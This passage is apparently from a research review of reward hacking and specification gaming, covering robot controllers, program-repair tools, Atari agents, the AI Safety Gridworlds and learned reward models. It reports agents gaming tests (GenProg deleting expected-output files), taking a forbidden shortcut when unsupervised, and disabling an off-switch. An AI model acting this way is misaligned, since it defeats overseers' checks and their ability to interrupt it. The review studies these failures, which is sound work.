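Robotics allows a better test, because researchers can score a controller in simulation and then run it on a physical robot. The simulated score is the proxy objective, and the score on the robot is the true objective. Researchers call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap.

Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) tested the effect of run length directly in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*. Twenty small two-wheeled robots had four minutes to gather on either of two black circles on the floor, and their score was the share of robots on the fuller circle at the end. A neural network with 50 adjustable numbers controlled each robot. In each iteration, the evolutionary algorithm tested 100 networks ten times each in simulation, kept the best 20 and made 80 mutated copies.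 The team ran the algorithm 30 times for 256 iterations and saved the best network from iterations 4, 16, 64 and 256 of each run (after 4,000, 16,000, 64,000 and 256,000 simulations). They then tested every saved network once more in simulation and once on the robots.

Between iterations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation but fell on the robots, and both changes were statistically significant. Birattari and colleagues call this overdesign, after overfitting, in which a network trains for so long that it learns the peculiarities of its examples. Their experiment is a controlled comparison of run length, and it is much stronger evidence than any of the anecdotes that more search can make the true result worse. But it covers one method and one task, and the team present it as preliminary.

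This example also stretches the word "exploit". Birattari and colleagues don't identify a trick that the later networks used and the earlier ones lacked. The later networks may just have fit more closely to many small features of the simulator that real robots do not share. If this counts as exploitation, people would struggle to notice it, because the simulated score kept improving and the worse performance showed up only in trials on real robots.

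In 2021 the same laboratory compared the basic evolutionary method from the 2016 experiment with three more advanced ones (Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues, *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*). Two of these, CMA-ES and xNES, adjust the statistical distribution from which they draw new candidates. The third, NEAT, evolves the wiring of the network as well as the strengths of its connections. The laboratory gave every method 200,000 simulations for each of five tasks, ran each method ten times per task and tested the results on 20 real robots.

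All the evolved networks did well in simulation and much worse on the robots, where they were only marginally better than a controller that moved at random. The few differences between the methods in simulation disappeared on the robots. The advanced methods had brought no relevant improvement in simulation, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a search that achieved a higher proxy score would have done worse on the robots. We can't tell for larger networks either, because the versions with an extra layer, and roughly 350 connections instead of 50, performed much like the others.

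The random controller scored about the same in simulation and on real robots, which suggests that the simulator was reasonably accurate for behaviour that no search had shaped. Hasselmann and colleagues think that friction was one of its main inaccuracies. Simulated robots slid past one another and along the walls, whereas real ones got stuck and formed clusters, mostly against the walls. Because contact did not hinder robots in the simulator, controllers evolved there were under no selection pressure to avoid it.

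A method called Chocolate lost much less performance when its controllers were moved from simulation to the real robots. It assembles controllers from six ready-made behaviours, such as moving towards light, and six conditions for switching between them. Hasselmann and colleagues attribute its success to the smaller range of controllers it can produce, which leaves less room to fit the simulator's peculiarities. This explanation is plausible and fits the idea that a more flexible policy can exploit more. But Chocolate also uses a different optimisation algorithm and hand-written building blocks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flexibility.

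The budget of 200,000 simulations may also have contributed to the drop. At 1,000 simulations per iteration, as in the 2016 experiment, it would give the basic method 200 iterations, far more than the 64 after which its real performance had declined. Hasselmann and colleagues did not test shorter runs, though they mention stopping early as a promising remedy. Koos and colleagues proposed another remedy, which uses occasional trials on real robots during the search to predict which controllers the simulator will evaluate inaccurately, and steers evolution away from them. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis observed in *20 Years of Reality Gap* that, after more than 20 years of evolutionary robotics, most experiments still took place in simulation, where such a drop would not be measured.

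## Automatic program repair and the size of the search space

Program repair offers more reliable counts of exploits than most of the examples so far, because software is easier to check than an evolved robot controller. Researchers can read the code or run more tests on it, without needing a robot.

A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests. The program fails at least one test, which exposes the bug, and passes others, which check behaviour that already works. The tool tries edits until it finds a version that passes every test. Passing the tests is the proxy objective, and a correct program is the true one. A set of edits, called a patch, is plausible if the patched program passes all the tests, and correct if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else. A plausible but incorrect patch is therefore an exploit, though often an uninteresting one.

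GenProg, first published in 2009, evolves patches and scores each one by the number of tests it passes. It targets code that runs during the failing test, and each edit either deletes code or copies in code from elsewhere in the same program.

### What GenProg's repairs were worth

Some of GenProg's exploits were simple. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another project the tests limited processor use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Westley Weimer, one of its developers, described a third case in a 2013 talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. A web server had a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit forms. GenProg removed POST handling and still passed all five tests. After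 the developers added a sixth test, it found a good repair.

A stranger exploit appeared only after several generations. The tests compared each program's output with correct output stored in files. According to Lehman and colleagues, one candidate deleted those files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that candidate and all its peers. A shorter run would have missed this exploit, but this is a single anecdote, and nothing in the account suggests that earlier candidates were rewarded for coming close to the exploit, so the timing may have been luck.

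In 2012 GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the 414 patches behind this figure. Only 110 passed the tests, and only 5 were correct, fixing 2 of the 105 bugs. By then other researchers had cited the 55 repairs as fact, which shows that unnoticed exploits can be reported as successes.

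Faulty scoring explains most of the patches that failed the tests. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. The developers of the programming language PHP had written their test script in PHP, and GenProg ran that script on the patched version of the language. A patch that crashed PHP therefore also crashed the script, and GenProg's scoring code wrongly counted the crash as a pass.

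Of the 110 patches that passed, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, for example by removing a line or returning from a function early. Such a patch passes when a test exercises a faulty feature and no other test needs that feature. For one bug, a badly written safety check in libtiff, the patches removed the check and reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

Qi, Long and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It tries fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug, in a fixed order, while GenProg's search space appears to contain tens of thousands. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. The comparison somewhat favours Kali because it ran with repaired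 scoring, whereas GenProg's original runs stopped whenever the faulty scoring accepted a patch. Some of those runs might otherwise have found a plausible patch. Still, a very simple search found many exploits.

### Random search against evolution

Evolutionary search may have little advantage over random search when exploits are this easy to find. *The Strength of Random Search on Automated Program Repair* (Qi, Mao and colleagues, 2014) compared RSRepair, which searches randomly, with GenProg, which uses evolution. RSRepair needed fewer candidate patches and test runs than GenProg on 23 of 24 bugs.

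The scoring helps explain this, because most bugs in GenProg's benchmark had only one failing test. If such a program has 100 tests, the faulty version already scores 99 and a plausible patch scores 100, so no intermediate score can show that a candidate is getting closer. Qi, Long and colleagues point out that evolution can easily turn into random search under these conditions. GenProg's algorithm was more elaborate than RSRepair's, but it was not a stronger search for these bugs.

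The result is also better evidence about speed than about repair. All 24 bugs came from the 55 that GenProg had supposedly fixed, and RSRepair used the same faulty scoring. The later audit found correct RSRepair patches for only 2 of the 24. RSRepair also abandons a candidate patch at its first failed test, so it runs fewer tests even if its candidates are no better.

A fairer comparison needs a separate measure of correctness. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used one to study 998 faulty versions of small programs from an introductory programming course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one generated mostly automatically. The repair tools used the instructor's tests while searching, and the researchers scored the resulting patches on the other set.

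GenProg's patches passed 68.7% of these held-out tests on average, and those of RSRepair (the study uses its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) passed 72.1%. The median was 75% for both. Smith and colleagues call the failures overfitting to the tests used in the search. Replacing random search with evolution therefore made little difference to the amount of overfitting. AE, a deterministic, non-evolutionary tool, did somewhat worse, with a mean of 64.2% and a median of 50%.

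### A larger space of patches

The best evidence on search spaces comes from SPR and Prophet, two tools that do not use evolution. Both generate a list of possible edits and test them in order of priority. SPR ranks the edits with hand-written rules, and Prophet ranks them with a statistical model trained on successful human patches. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Long and Rinard (2016) varied the space of edits while keeping the bugs, tests and time limit the same.

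They found that 36 of GenProg's 105 benchmark bugs were deliberate changes to the programs, so they used the other 69. They varied three things: how many suspicious statements a tool could edit (100, 200, 300 or 2,000), whether it could write richer conditions, such as "less than" comparisons, and whether it could insert richer expressions, such as the sum of two variables. This gave 16 search spaces for each bug.

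For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the 16 search spaces contained a correct patch. Long and Rinard ran both tools on the other 24 bugs in every space, with 12 hours for each run. These 768 runs took more than 9,000 hours of processor time. They then labelled each plausible patch as correct or incorrect. They judged the distinction clear in every case, since the correct patches were small and matched what the programs' developers had done.

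The table shows the results for the 24 bugs in five of the search spaces. The standard space for both tools has 200 statements and no richer edits.

| Tool and search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | First plausible patch correct | First plausible patch incorrect | No plausible patch in 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, 100 statements | 16 | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Prophet, 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 15 | 7 | 2 |
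| Prophet, 200, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Prophet, 2,000 statements | 20 | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Prophet, 2,000, both richer edits | 24 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| SPR, 100 statements | 16 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| SPR, 200 statements (standard) | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| SPR, 200, richer conditions | 19 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| SPR, 2,000 statements | 20 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| SPR, 2,000, both richer edits | 24 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

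Expanding the search from 100 to 200 statements helped both Prophet and SPR. Beyond that, larger spaces contained correct patches for more bugs, but the tools found a correct patch first for fewer bugs. In the largest space, all 24 bugs had a correct patch, yet Prophet's correct repairs fell from 15 to 6 and SPR's from 11 to 7.

Long and Rinard give two reasons, which the Prophet rows separate well. One is that the search can reach incorrect patches before correct ones. Allowing richer conditions at 200 statements raised the number of plausible patches that Prophet found in 12 hours from 2,849 to 11,415. The number of bugs with no plausible patch stayed at 2, but the first plausible patch was correct for four fewer bugs and incorrect for four more.

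If a space has one correct patch and *k* plausible but incorrect ones, and the tool tests them in random order, the correct patch comes first with probability 1/(*k* + 1). With 99 incorrect patches that is 1%. If the space grows and *k* quadruples, it falls to about 0.25%. These numbers are realistic for most of the programs, where plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one or more. Prophet does far better than random order because its model tests likely patches first, and SPR's ordering rules also help. SPR's count of plausible patches rose about as much as Prophet's, but its first patches were no worse, presumably because its rules placed most of the new ones later.

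The other reason is limited time. Prophet also made four fewer correct repairs when the limit was raised from 200 to 2,000 statements without richer edits. The number of incorrect first patches stayed at 7, but the number of bugs with no plausible patch rose from 2 to 6, because Prophet had many more candidates to test and ran out of time before it reached a plausible one.

The results for exploitation are less consistent than those for repair. Between the standard space and the largest, the number of bugs whose first plausible patch was incorrect rose from 7 to 11 for Prophet but fell from 10 to 9 for SPR. A larger space contained more exploits, but it did not always make a tool more likely to return one within 12 hours. In ordinary use both tools would return a higher share of incorrect patches than the table shows, because Long and Rinard excluded from these runs the 45 bugs without a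 correct patch, for which any plausible patch would have been an exploit.

### A larger space is not a longer search

Long and Rinard varied the range of patches the tools could find but kept the time limit at 12 hours, so the tools covered a smaller fraction of the larger search spaces. A larger policy network similarly widens the range of possible behaviours, whereas a longer training run explores the same range more thoroughly.

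If the tool returns the first plausible patch it finds, more time can only change the outcome for bugs that had no plausible patch after 12 hours. The table shows 7 such bugs for Prophet in the largest space. Even if more time had led to correct repairs for all of them, Prophet's total would have risen from 6 to 13, short of the 15 it found in the standard space. SPR's total could have risen from 7 to 15, which is more than its 11 in the standard space. The larger space itself therefore caused at least part of Prophet's loss, while the time limit could explain all of SPR's.

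A tool that kept searching after its first plausible patch would find more patches but could not use the tests to choose among them, because correct and incorrect plausible patches have the same perfect score. In the cart example, by contrast, the honest route scored 60 points and shuttling scored 40, so a search that found both would keep the honest one. Long and Rinard considered a developer who reviews up to ten plausible patches for each bug. In the standard space this would raise Prophet's total from 15 to 16 and SPR's from 11 to 14, but only because a person would be judging which patches were correct.

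Prophet and SPR can also be compared within the same search space. In the standard space, Prophet's first patch was incorrect for 7 bugs and SPR's for 10. Prophet, the better algorithm, exploited the tests less often because it used information about correct patches that the tests did not contain. This is a different kind of strength from being better at maximising the proxy. Prophet's advantage did not hold in the largest space, where it returned one fewer correct patch than SPR and two more incorrect ones.

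### Better tests

If incorrect patches get through gaps in the tests, better tests should remove many of them, and the results for PHP support this. PHP had 8,471 tests, about eleven times as many as any other program in the benchmark. The explored spaces typically held tens of plausible patches for each PHP bug, compared with hundreds to a thousand for bugs in the other programs. For three PHP bugs, only correct patches passed the tests. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to the stronger tests, which is reasonable, although PHP is a single program and differs from the others in more than its tests. Even with PHP's stronger tests, the number of bugs for which Prophet's first patch was correct fell from 10 in the standard space to 4 in the largest.

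Smith and colleagues gave GenProg and RSRepair 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the instructor's tests, and patches generated with larger sets passed more of the held-out tests. The trend was statistically significant for both tools, but the size of the test set explained little of the variation between patches.

The source of the tests mattered more. Patches found with the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches found with the generated tests did on the instructor's. In one example, a student's program was supposed to return the median of three numbers. It passed five of the six generated tests and six of the instructor's seven. GenProg found a patch that passed all six generated tests. Among other changes, the patch made the program return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. This is often wrong, and the patched program passed only five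 of the instructor's tests. Half of the generated tests contained repeated numbers, which made such mistakes harder to catch.

Students' patches to their own programs also overfitted, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between these and the tools' patches. Shortening GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting, though one might expect a smaller edit to have less room for special cases.

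Closing the gaps in the tests doesn't guarantee a correct repair. Qi, Long and colleagues repeated the GenProg runs that had produced incorrect patches, with corrected scoring and new tests that caught those patches. GenProg found 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all incorrect. After the team added two more tests, GenProg found none. In Lehman and colleagues' account, by contrast, better tests or restrictions on what the programs could do eventually led GenProg to proper repairs. The difference probably depends on whether GenProg's search space contained a correct patch. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's. For most of these bugs, an exploit may have been the best GenProg could find, however long it ran.

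Later work has mostly confirmed that overfitting is a problem. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) added automatically generated tests for 224 Java bugs. The new tests often changed which patch a tool produced but were not effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. One difficulty is that a test needs a correct answer to check against, and a generator that takes its answers from the faulty program may copy the bug. Researchers have also found overfitting in tools that derive patches from logical constraints instead of testing many candidates.

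Later work gives less direct support for the effect of search-space size. In one experiment, GenProg found more correct patches in fewer trials when researchers gave it a more accurate location for the faulty code. This fits Long and Rinard's case for a well-targeted space, but it is evidence about accuracy rather than size. Newer coding agents use language models, which bring far more outside knowledge to a repair than Prophet did. In *SpecBench*, stronger models had smaller reward-hacking gaps, which is consistent with Prophet's advantage over SPR in the standard space, but the benchmark did not isolate the effect of a larger search space.

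## Different algorithms on Q*bert and the safety gridworlds

Atari games suit comparisons between algorithms because every algorithm can play the same program, and the program keeps score. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing the colour of each one, and completes the level by recolouring them all. Enemies chase the player, including a purple, spring-like creature called Coily. A player who hops off the edge loses a life.

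*Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) compared two evolution strategies on Q*bert and seven other Atari games. An evolution strategy keeps one policy, makes many slightly altered copies called offspring, and shifts the policy towards the ones that score well. OpenAI had published one of the strategies in 2017, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues rebuilt it with OpenAI's help. The other was a much simpler method from the 1970s.

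### Two exploits from the simpler method

Both methods trained a network with about 1.7 million parameters and produced 798 offspring per step, each of which played one game. The simpler method built its next network from a weighted average of the 50 best offspring. OpenAI's method used the ranking of all 798 to estimate which changes to the network raised the score.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran each method three times per game, for ten hours on 400 processors. They labeled the results "5 hours" because 800 processors would have needed half the time. They also saved each policy after two hours, or after a billion frames if that came sooner, and labeled it "1 hour". Every saved policy then played 30 evaluation games, which began with up to 30 idle moves to vary the conditions.

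The table shows average Q*bert scores. Each column ranks its three runs separately, so a row does not necessarily follow a single run.

| Run | OpenAI's method, 1 hour | Simpler method, 1 hour | OpenAI's method, 5 hours | Simpler method, 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 8,275 | 8,000 | 12,775 | 263,242 |
| Middle | 1,400 | 6,625 | 5,075 | 16,673 |
| Worst | 1,250 | 5,850 | 4,300 | 5,137 |

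The average of 263,242 comes from a bug in the game. The agent completes the first level and then hops between platforms, seemingly at random. The game does not move on to the second level, for reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not identify. The platforms blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the time limit ends the game.

The policy could not do this reliably, and 22 of its 30 evaluation games ended with a low score. The standard deviation of the scores was 433,050, well above their average. Eight games worth about 970,000 points each and 22 worth a few thousand would produce almost exactly that average and standard deviation. If the scores split that way, the policy did worse in a typical game than OpenAI's best run, which scored 12,775 every time.

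In the simpler method's other exploit, the agent gathers some points, stops trying to finish the level and waits for Coily to come close. It then hops off the pyramid and Coily follows. The agent loses a life, but the points for killing Coily are enough to earn a new one, so it keeps repeating the trick.

Both behaviours are exploits if the true objective is to play through the levels. But Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared scores and did not measure progress through the game separately.

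### Longer runs or a different algorithm?

Longer search made a difference. None of the six policies saved at 1 hour scored anywhere near a million, but one of the six saved at 5 hours did, in the same game with the same scoring. That policy came from one of only three runs of the simpler method, and one success in three runs is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Extra time often brought no improvement. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw both methods stay on plateaus for long periods, and in the submarine game Seaquest most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

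The difference between the algorithms is harder to interpret. OpenAI's method is more elaborate, but it was not clearly the stronger search. Over 24 pairs of runs across the eight games, the simpler method did significantly better in 9 and significantly worse in 7. Even if the choice of algorithm made no difference, a bug found in only one of six runs would have had an even chance of appearing in one of the simpler method's three runs.

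The simpler method also had more chances to produce odd behavior. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran it three times with each of six parent counts, including 50, for a total of 18 runs per game, compared with three for OpenAI's method. They do not say which run produced the Coily trick. Implementation also matters. OpenAI originally reported 147.5 points on Q*bert, while the three runs of the rebuilt version scored between 1,250 and 8,275 at 1 hour.

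The simpler method's weighting of offspring may still have helped it. It gives the best of the 798 offspring about 8% of the weight in the next policy, whereas OpenAI's method gives the best one about 0.25%. A single lucky discovery therefore changes the simpler method's policy much more. Both methods use only the offspring's ranking, so winning by a million points counts the same as winning narrowly. Testing this explanation would take many more runs of each method.

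At least one person seems to have found the bug by hand. In an AtariAge forum thread that mckafka99 (2018) started after the news coverage, a player called FujiSkunk recalled triggering it often enough to be sure that the game was at fault. FujiSkunk used to push the joystick while the end-of-level bonus was still running, hoping for a head start on the next level, but always died before getting any benefit and never noticed the extra points. FujiSkunk also knew a version of the Coily trick that worked every time.

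Such memories are weak evidence, especially since FujiSkunk recognised the bug only after seeing the agent's version. But another forum member reported reproducing it on a console by copying the agent's route and pausing briefly before moving. The bug may therefore be fairly easy to trigger by accident, and the hard part may be surviving long enough to gain points from it. Evolution has an advantage over human players because it selects on the score, so it can preserve a high-scoring accident that a person would not notice.

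### High scores that nobody explained

Other agents have scored hundreds of thousands of points on Q*bert, one of them before the bug became widely known. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (October 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which extends DQN by learning a range of possible future scores instead of just their average. In that paper, DQN scored 13,117 on Q*bert and one version of QR-DQN scored 26,646. A second version, which differed only in how its learning rule treated small errors, scored 572,510.

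HyperAI's leaderboard *Atari Games On Atari 2600 Qbert* collects scores from many papers. Its figures for QR-DQN and Ape-X match those in the original papers.

| Agent | Main feature | Q*bert score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | Adjusts how much it explores | 580,328 |
| QR-DQN (second version) | Learns a range of possible scores | 572,510 |
| R2D2 | Many parallel players and a network with memory | 408,850 |
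| IMPALA (deep network) | Many parallel players feeding a central learner | 351,200 |
| Ape-X | 360 parallel players feeding a central learner | 302,391 |
| MuZero | Plans ahead with a learned model of the game | 72,276 |

No published report appears to link any of these agents to the blinking platforms, and a score alone is not enough to tell whether they used the bug. An agent that triggered it in 60% of its games, for a million points each time, would average around 600,000, but an agent that played very well by ordinary means could reach the same average. Toromanoff and colleagues list a human record of 2,400,000 for the game, although players set such records over several hours. Scores for each evaluation game would help, because a split between almost a million and a few thousand would suggest the bug, and footage of the games would be better evidence still.

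The figures are hard to compare even as plain scores. The QR-DQN paper reports the best evaluation during training, which favours an agent that occasionally scores very high. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (2018), the Ape-X paper, notes that some final scores exceed those seen in training because the evaluation games could last longer. Many reinforcement learning agents train with every reward capped at 1, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues left rewards uncapped, so the agents were not all maximising the same proxy.

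The ranking does not follow the general strength of the algorithms either. DeepMind (2020) presented Agent57 as the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in a standard set, yet on Q*bert it barely outscored QR-DQN. MuZero, also later and more sophisticated than QR-DQN, scored about an eighth as much. If these totals include some exploitation, they don't suggest that it grew steadily as algorithms improved. *IMPALA* (2018) tested a shallow and a deep network on the Atari games, so footage of both playing Q*bert could at least show whether network size mattered.

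### Flaws that weaker agents could not reach

Montezuma's Revenge gives better evidence that some exploits require a strong search. The player explores a maze of rooms in which rewards are so rare that DQN and the higher-scoring version of QR-DQN both scored zero. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) introduced a method for exploring such games, and its agent encountered a bug that nobody had documented. If the agent jumps from a rope to a particular platform while carrying a key, the key disappears and the agent receives a reward. The key later reappears in the first room, so the agent can fetch it and repeat this indefinitely. The loop keeps the agent on the same level and stops it from exploring further.

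Picking up the key earns points, so an agent that scores zero has never got far enough to use the bug. Stronger exploration made this exploit reachable, as Krakovna and colleagues suggested a better algorithm might. However, although the bug was undocumented, other capable agents may have triggered it earlier and collected the reward a few times without anybody noticing.

Strong agents can also reach bugs that lower their scores. *First return, then explore* (2020) tested Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising places before exploring further. When its score in Montezuma's Revenge passed one million, the counter rolled over and the software recorded a penalty of a million points. No earlier agent had come close to triggering this bug. The researchers patched it, which allowed Go-Explore to beat the human record of 1.2 million.

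One version of Go-Explore also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly, since dying didn't reduce its score. It then often reached the end of the level with no lives left, where another bug blocked its progress. The researchers therefore ended that version's games at the first death. Both repairs were reasonable, but they mean Go-Explore and earlier agents played under different rules.

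Toromanoff and colleagues found the same kind of rollover in Asterix, Video Pinball and Defender. Their first Asterix agent played almost perfectly, but its recorded score repeatedly climbed to a million and then collapsed, so a weaker agent could have appeared better. An Atari score alone may not show whether an agent played well or used an exploit.

The reward loops that Toromanoff and colleagues observed were much easier to reach. Besides Bank Heist, they saw loops in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Kangaroo, the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. The researchers suspect that capping rewards at 1, as in Bowling, made this worse by shrinking any bonus for a new level.

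They trained two algorithms on these games, Rainbow (DQN with six improvements) and a stronger variant called Rainbow-IQN, but do not report whether the stronger one got stuck less often. They had five runs of each on Krull, so they could have made at least a small count. Their safeguard against stuck games ended a game only after five minutes without any reward, so it could not break the loops.

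### The same exploits in the safety gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small environments that make the difference between the proxy and the true objective explicit. Each environment is a grid of at most ten by ten cells, on which the agent moves one cell at a time for up to 100 steps. The agent sees its reward but not the performance function, which separately measures what the designers want. An Atari score does not provide this second measure.

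The team trained Rainbow and A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, for one million steps in each environment. Five of the environments had a flaw that an agent could exploit.

| Environment | Intended behaviour | Exploit | A2C | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent supervisor | Always take the long path to the goal | Take a forbidden shortcut when the supervisor is away | Yes | Yes |
| Boat race | Sail around the track | Move back and forth over one reward tile | Yes | Yes |
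| Side effects | Leave a box where the agent can move it back | Push the box where it gets stuck, to save time | Yes | Yes |
| Tomato watering | Water the tomatoes | Step into a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | Yes | Yes |
| Off-switch | Accept possible interruptions | Press a button that disables them | Yes | No |

Two quite different algorithms learned the same four exploits. The grids are tiny and the exploits take only a few moves, so any algorithm that learned to maximise the reward would probably find them. In the boat race, moving back and forth earns exactly as much as sailing around the track, so more search could not have corrected the behaviour.

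In the off-switch environment, the agent has to pass through a cell that stops it half the time. A stopped agent stays there until the episode ends, losing a point per step. A2C learns from the results of its own behaviour, including the interruptions, so it learned that disabling them raised its score. Rainbow estimates the value of the best available action as if it could always carry that action out. When an interruption replaced its chosen move, Rainbow learned only about the replacement, so the interruption did not lower its estimate of the move it had chosen.

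This behaviour depended on a small change to Rainbow's code, which made it learn from the move it actually made instead of the one it had chosen. Because the behaviour came from a detail of the learning rule, it doesn't show that either algorithm searches better. Pressing the button would have earned slightly more reward, so Rainbow avoided the exploit by falling short of the maximum.

Another environment isolates the effect of the learning rule more cleanly. The agent can drink whisky for 5 points on its way to gold worth 50, but drinking makes it move at random 90% of the time. Standard Rainbow drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues replaced its learning rule with one that, like A2C's, accounts for the agent's actual behaviour, the agent learned to walk around the flask. Drinking is a mistake rather than an exploit because it lowers the agent's own reward, but the experiment shows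 that changing one component can reverse what an agent learns.

The gridworlds are a weaker test of how often exploits occur. Leike and colleagues trained 20 copies of each agent and discarded the worst-performing quarter, which may have included runs that never found the exploit. They also had to tune both algorithms considerably before the agents maximised even the visible reward, so the amount of exploitation may depend on that tuning.

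### Five algorithms in fifteen environments

Shihab and colleagues attempted the broadest comparison, with five algorithms: PPO, SAC, DQN, A3C and Rainbow. They ran these on five Atari games, four simulated walking or running robots, three navigation grids and three custom tasks designed to provoke hacking. In the episodes that experts labelled, the overall hacking rate was 21.3%, ranging from 17.8% with SAC to 26.4% with A3C. Including the episodes that the detectors labelled raised the rates to 19.3% for SAC and 28.9% for A3C.

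Six detectors examined each episode, and an episode without an expert label counted as hacking if at least three of them flagged it. The detectors look for:

- an unusual ratio of proxy reward to true reward
- abnormal patterns in the rewards
- a drop in the correlation between proxy and true reward
- unusual sequences of actions
- scores far outside the normal range
- unauthorised changes to the reward calculation

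Three of these signs (abnormal reward patterns, unusual actions and extreme scores) can appear together without any exploit. Shihab and colleagues attribute A3C's high rate to its aggressive exploration, but an agent that explores erratically will produce more unusual action sequences, so the detectors could partly be measuring exploration.

The expert labels avoid that problem. If the experts labelled the same number of episodes for each algorithm, about 431, the gap between A3C and SAC would be roughly three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But that calculation treats episodes as independent, and episodes from the same training run tend to resemble one another.

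The algorithms also may not have been tested under equal conditions. SAC was designed for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, while DQN and Rainbow choose from a fixed list, such as the positions of a joystick. Shihab and colleagues don't explain how they adapted SAC to Atari, or DQN and Rainbow to the robots. If SAC ran mostly on the robots, the environments may explain its low rate, because experts found hacking in 28.7% of Atari episodes but only 16.2% of robot episodes, a wider gap than the one between A3C and SAC.

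Their result on training time has a similar weakness. They report that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, once agents were capable enough to discover exploits, which fits the idea that longer search finds more. But the correlation detector uses the start of training as its baseline for normal behaviour, so it would tend to miss an exploit that was present from the beginning. The 15,247 episodes also amount to only about 20 per run, since there were ten runs for each of the 75 combinations of algorithm and environment, so the rates depend heavily on which part of training those 20 came from.

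Even if A3C does exploit more than SAC, the difference is weak evidence about search strength. Shihab and colleagues did not rank the algorithms by how well they maximise reward, and SAC is newer. In their 600-run experiment on reward functions, aligning the reward closely with the true objective lowered the hacking rate by 31.2 percentage points, more than three times the gap between A3C and SAC.

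## Longer training against learned rewards and learned simulators

An Atari score reveals exploits much better when the agent trains on something else and researchers use the score only as a check. Some researchers replace the score with a reward model, a neural network that predicts how good each moment of play is. Others replace the whole game with a learned simulator, a network that predicts what will happen next. Either way, the flawed part is a trained model, and the real game provides the true objective. Researchers can then train the agent for longer, or have it plan further ahead, without changing the task.

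### A frozen reward model

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. In most experiments the annotator was a program that judged clips by the game's real score, which removed human error. The agents also learned from recordings of an expert player. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, and the reward model learned from new comparisons every 100,000 steps. Even the largest number of comparisons, 6,800, covered less than 1% of the agent's experience.

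The team then froze the reward model from the most successful run on each game and trained a new agent from scratch against it. This kept the proxy objective fixed, so the learning curve shows the effect of training length.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents finished with much lower scores than agents trained with a changing reward model. The published curves for these games show the predicted reward rising while the real score drops sharply, as the agent learns to exploit loopholes in the reward model. The agents would have played better if training had stopped before the drop.

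Ibarz and colleagues report no such collapse in the other six games (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert and Seaquest). The curves show only one run for each of the three affected games, so we can't tell from them how often a collapse happens or how much its timing varies.

The three affected games are the ones the team added because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none, so comparing them gives the reward model little information. Comparisons also don't record the size of a reward, since 10 points against 11 gets the same label as 10 against 100. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model often got the timing of a reward slightly wrong, which an agent can exploit in some games. The agent might collect predicted reward by repeatedly approaching an item without picking it up.

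When the reward model kept learning, the real score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially if the labels contained errors. The exploit then appeared in the clips, the annotator marked it as worse, and the model stopped rewarding it. Exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen. Longer training therefore did not necessarily lead to lasting exploitation, although in these runs the reward model improved along with the agent.

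### Later tests of training time

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues followed up the frozen-model test with an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the first agent trained alongside the reward model, up to 8 million steps, but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each training length they produced ten reward models, froze them and trained five new agents on each.

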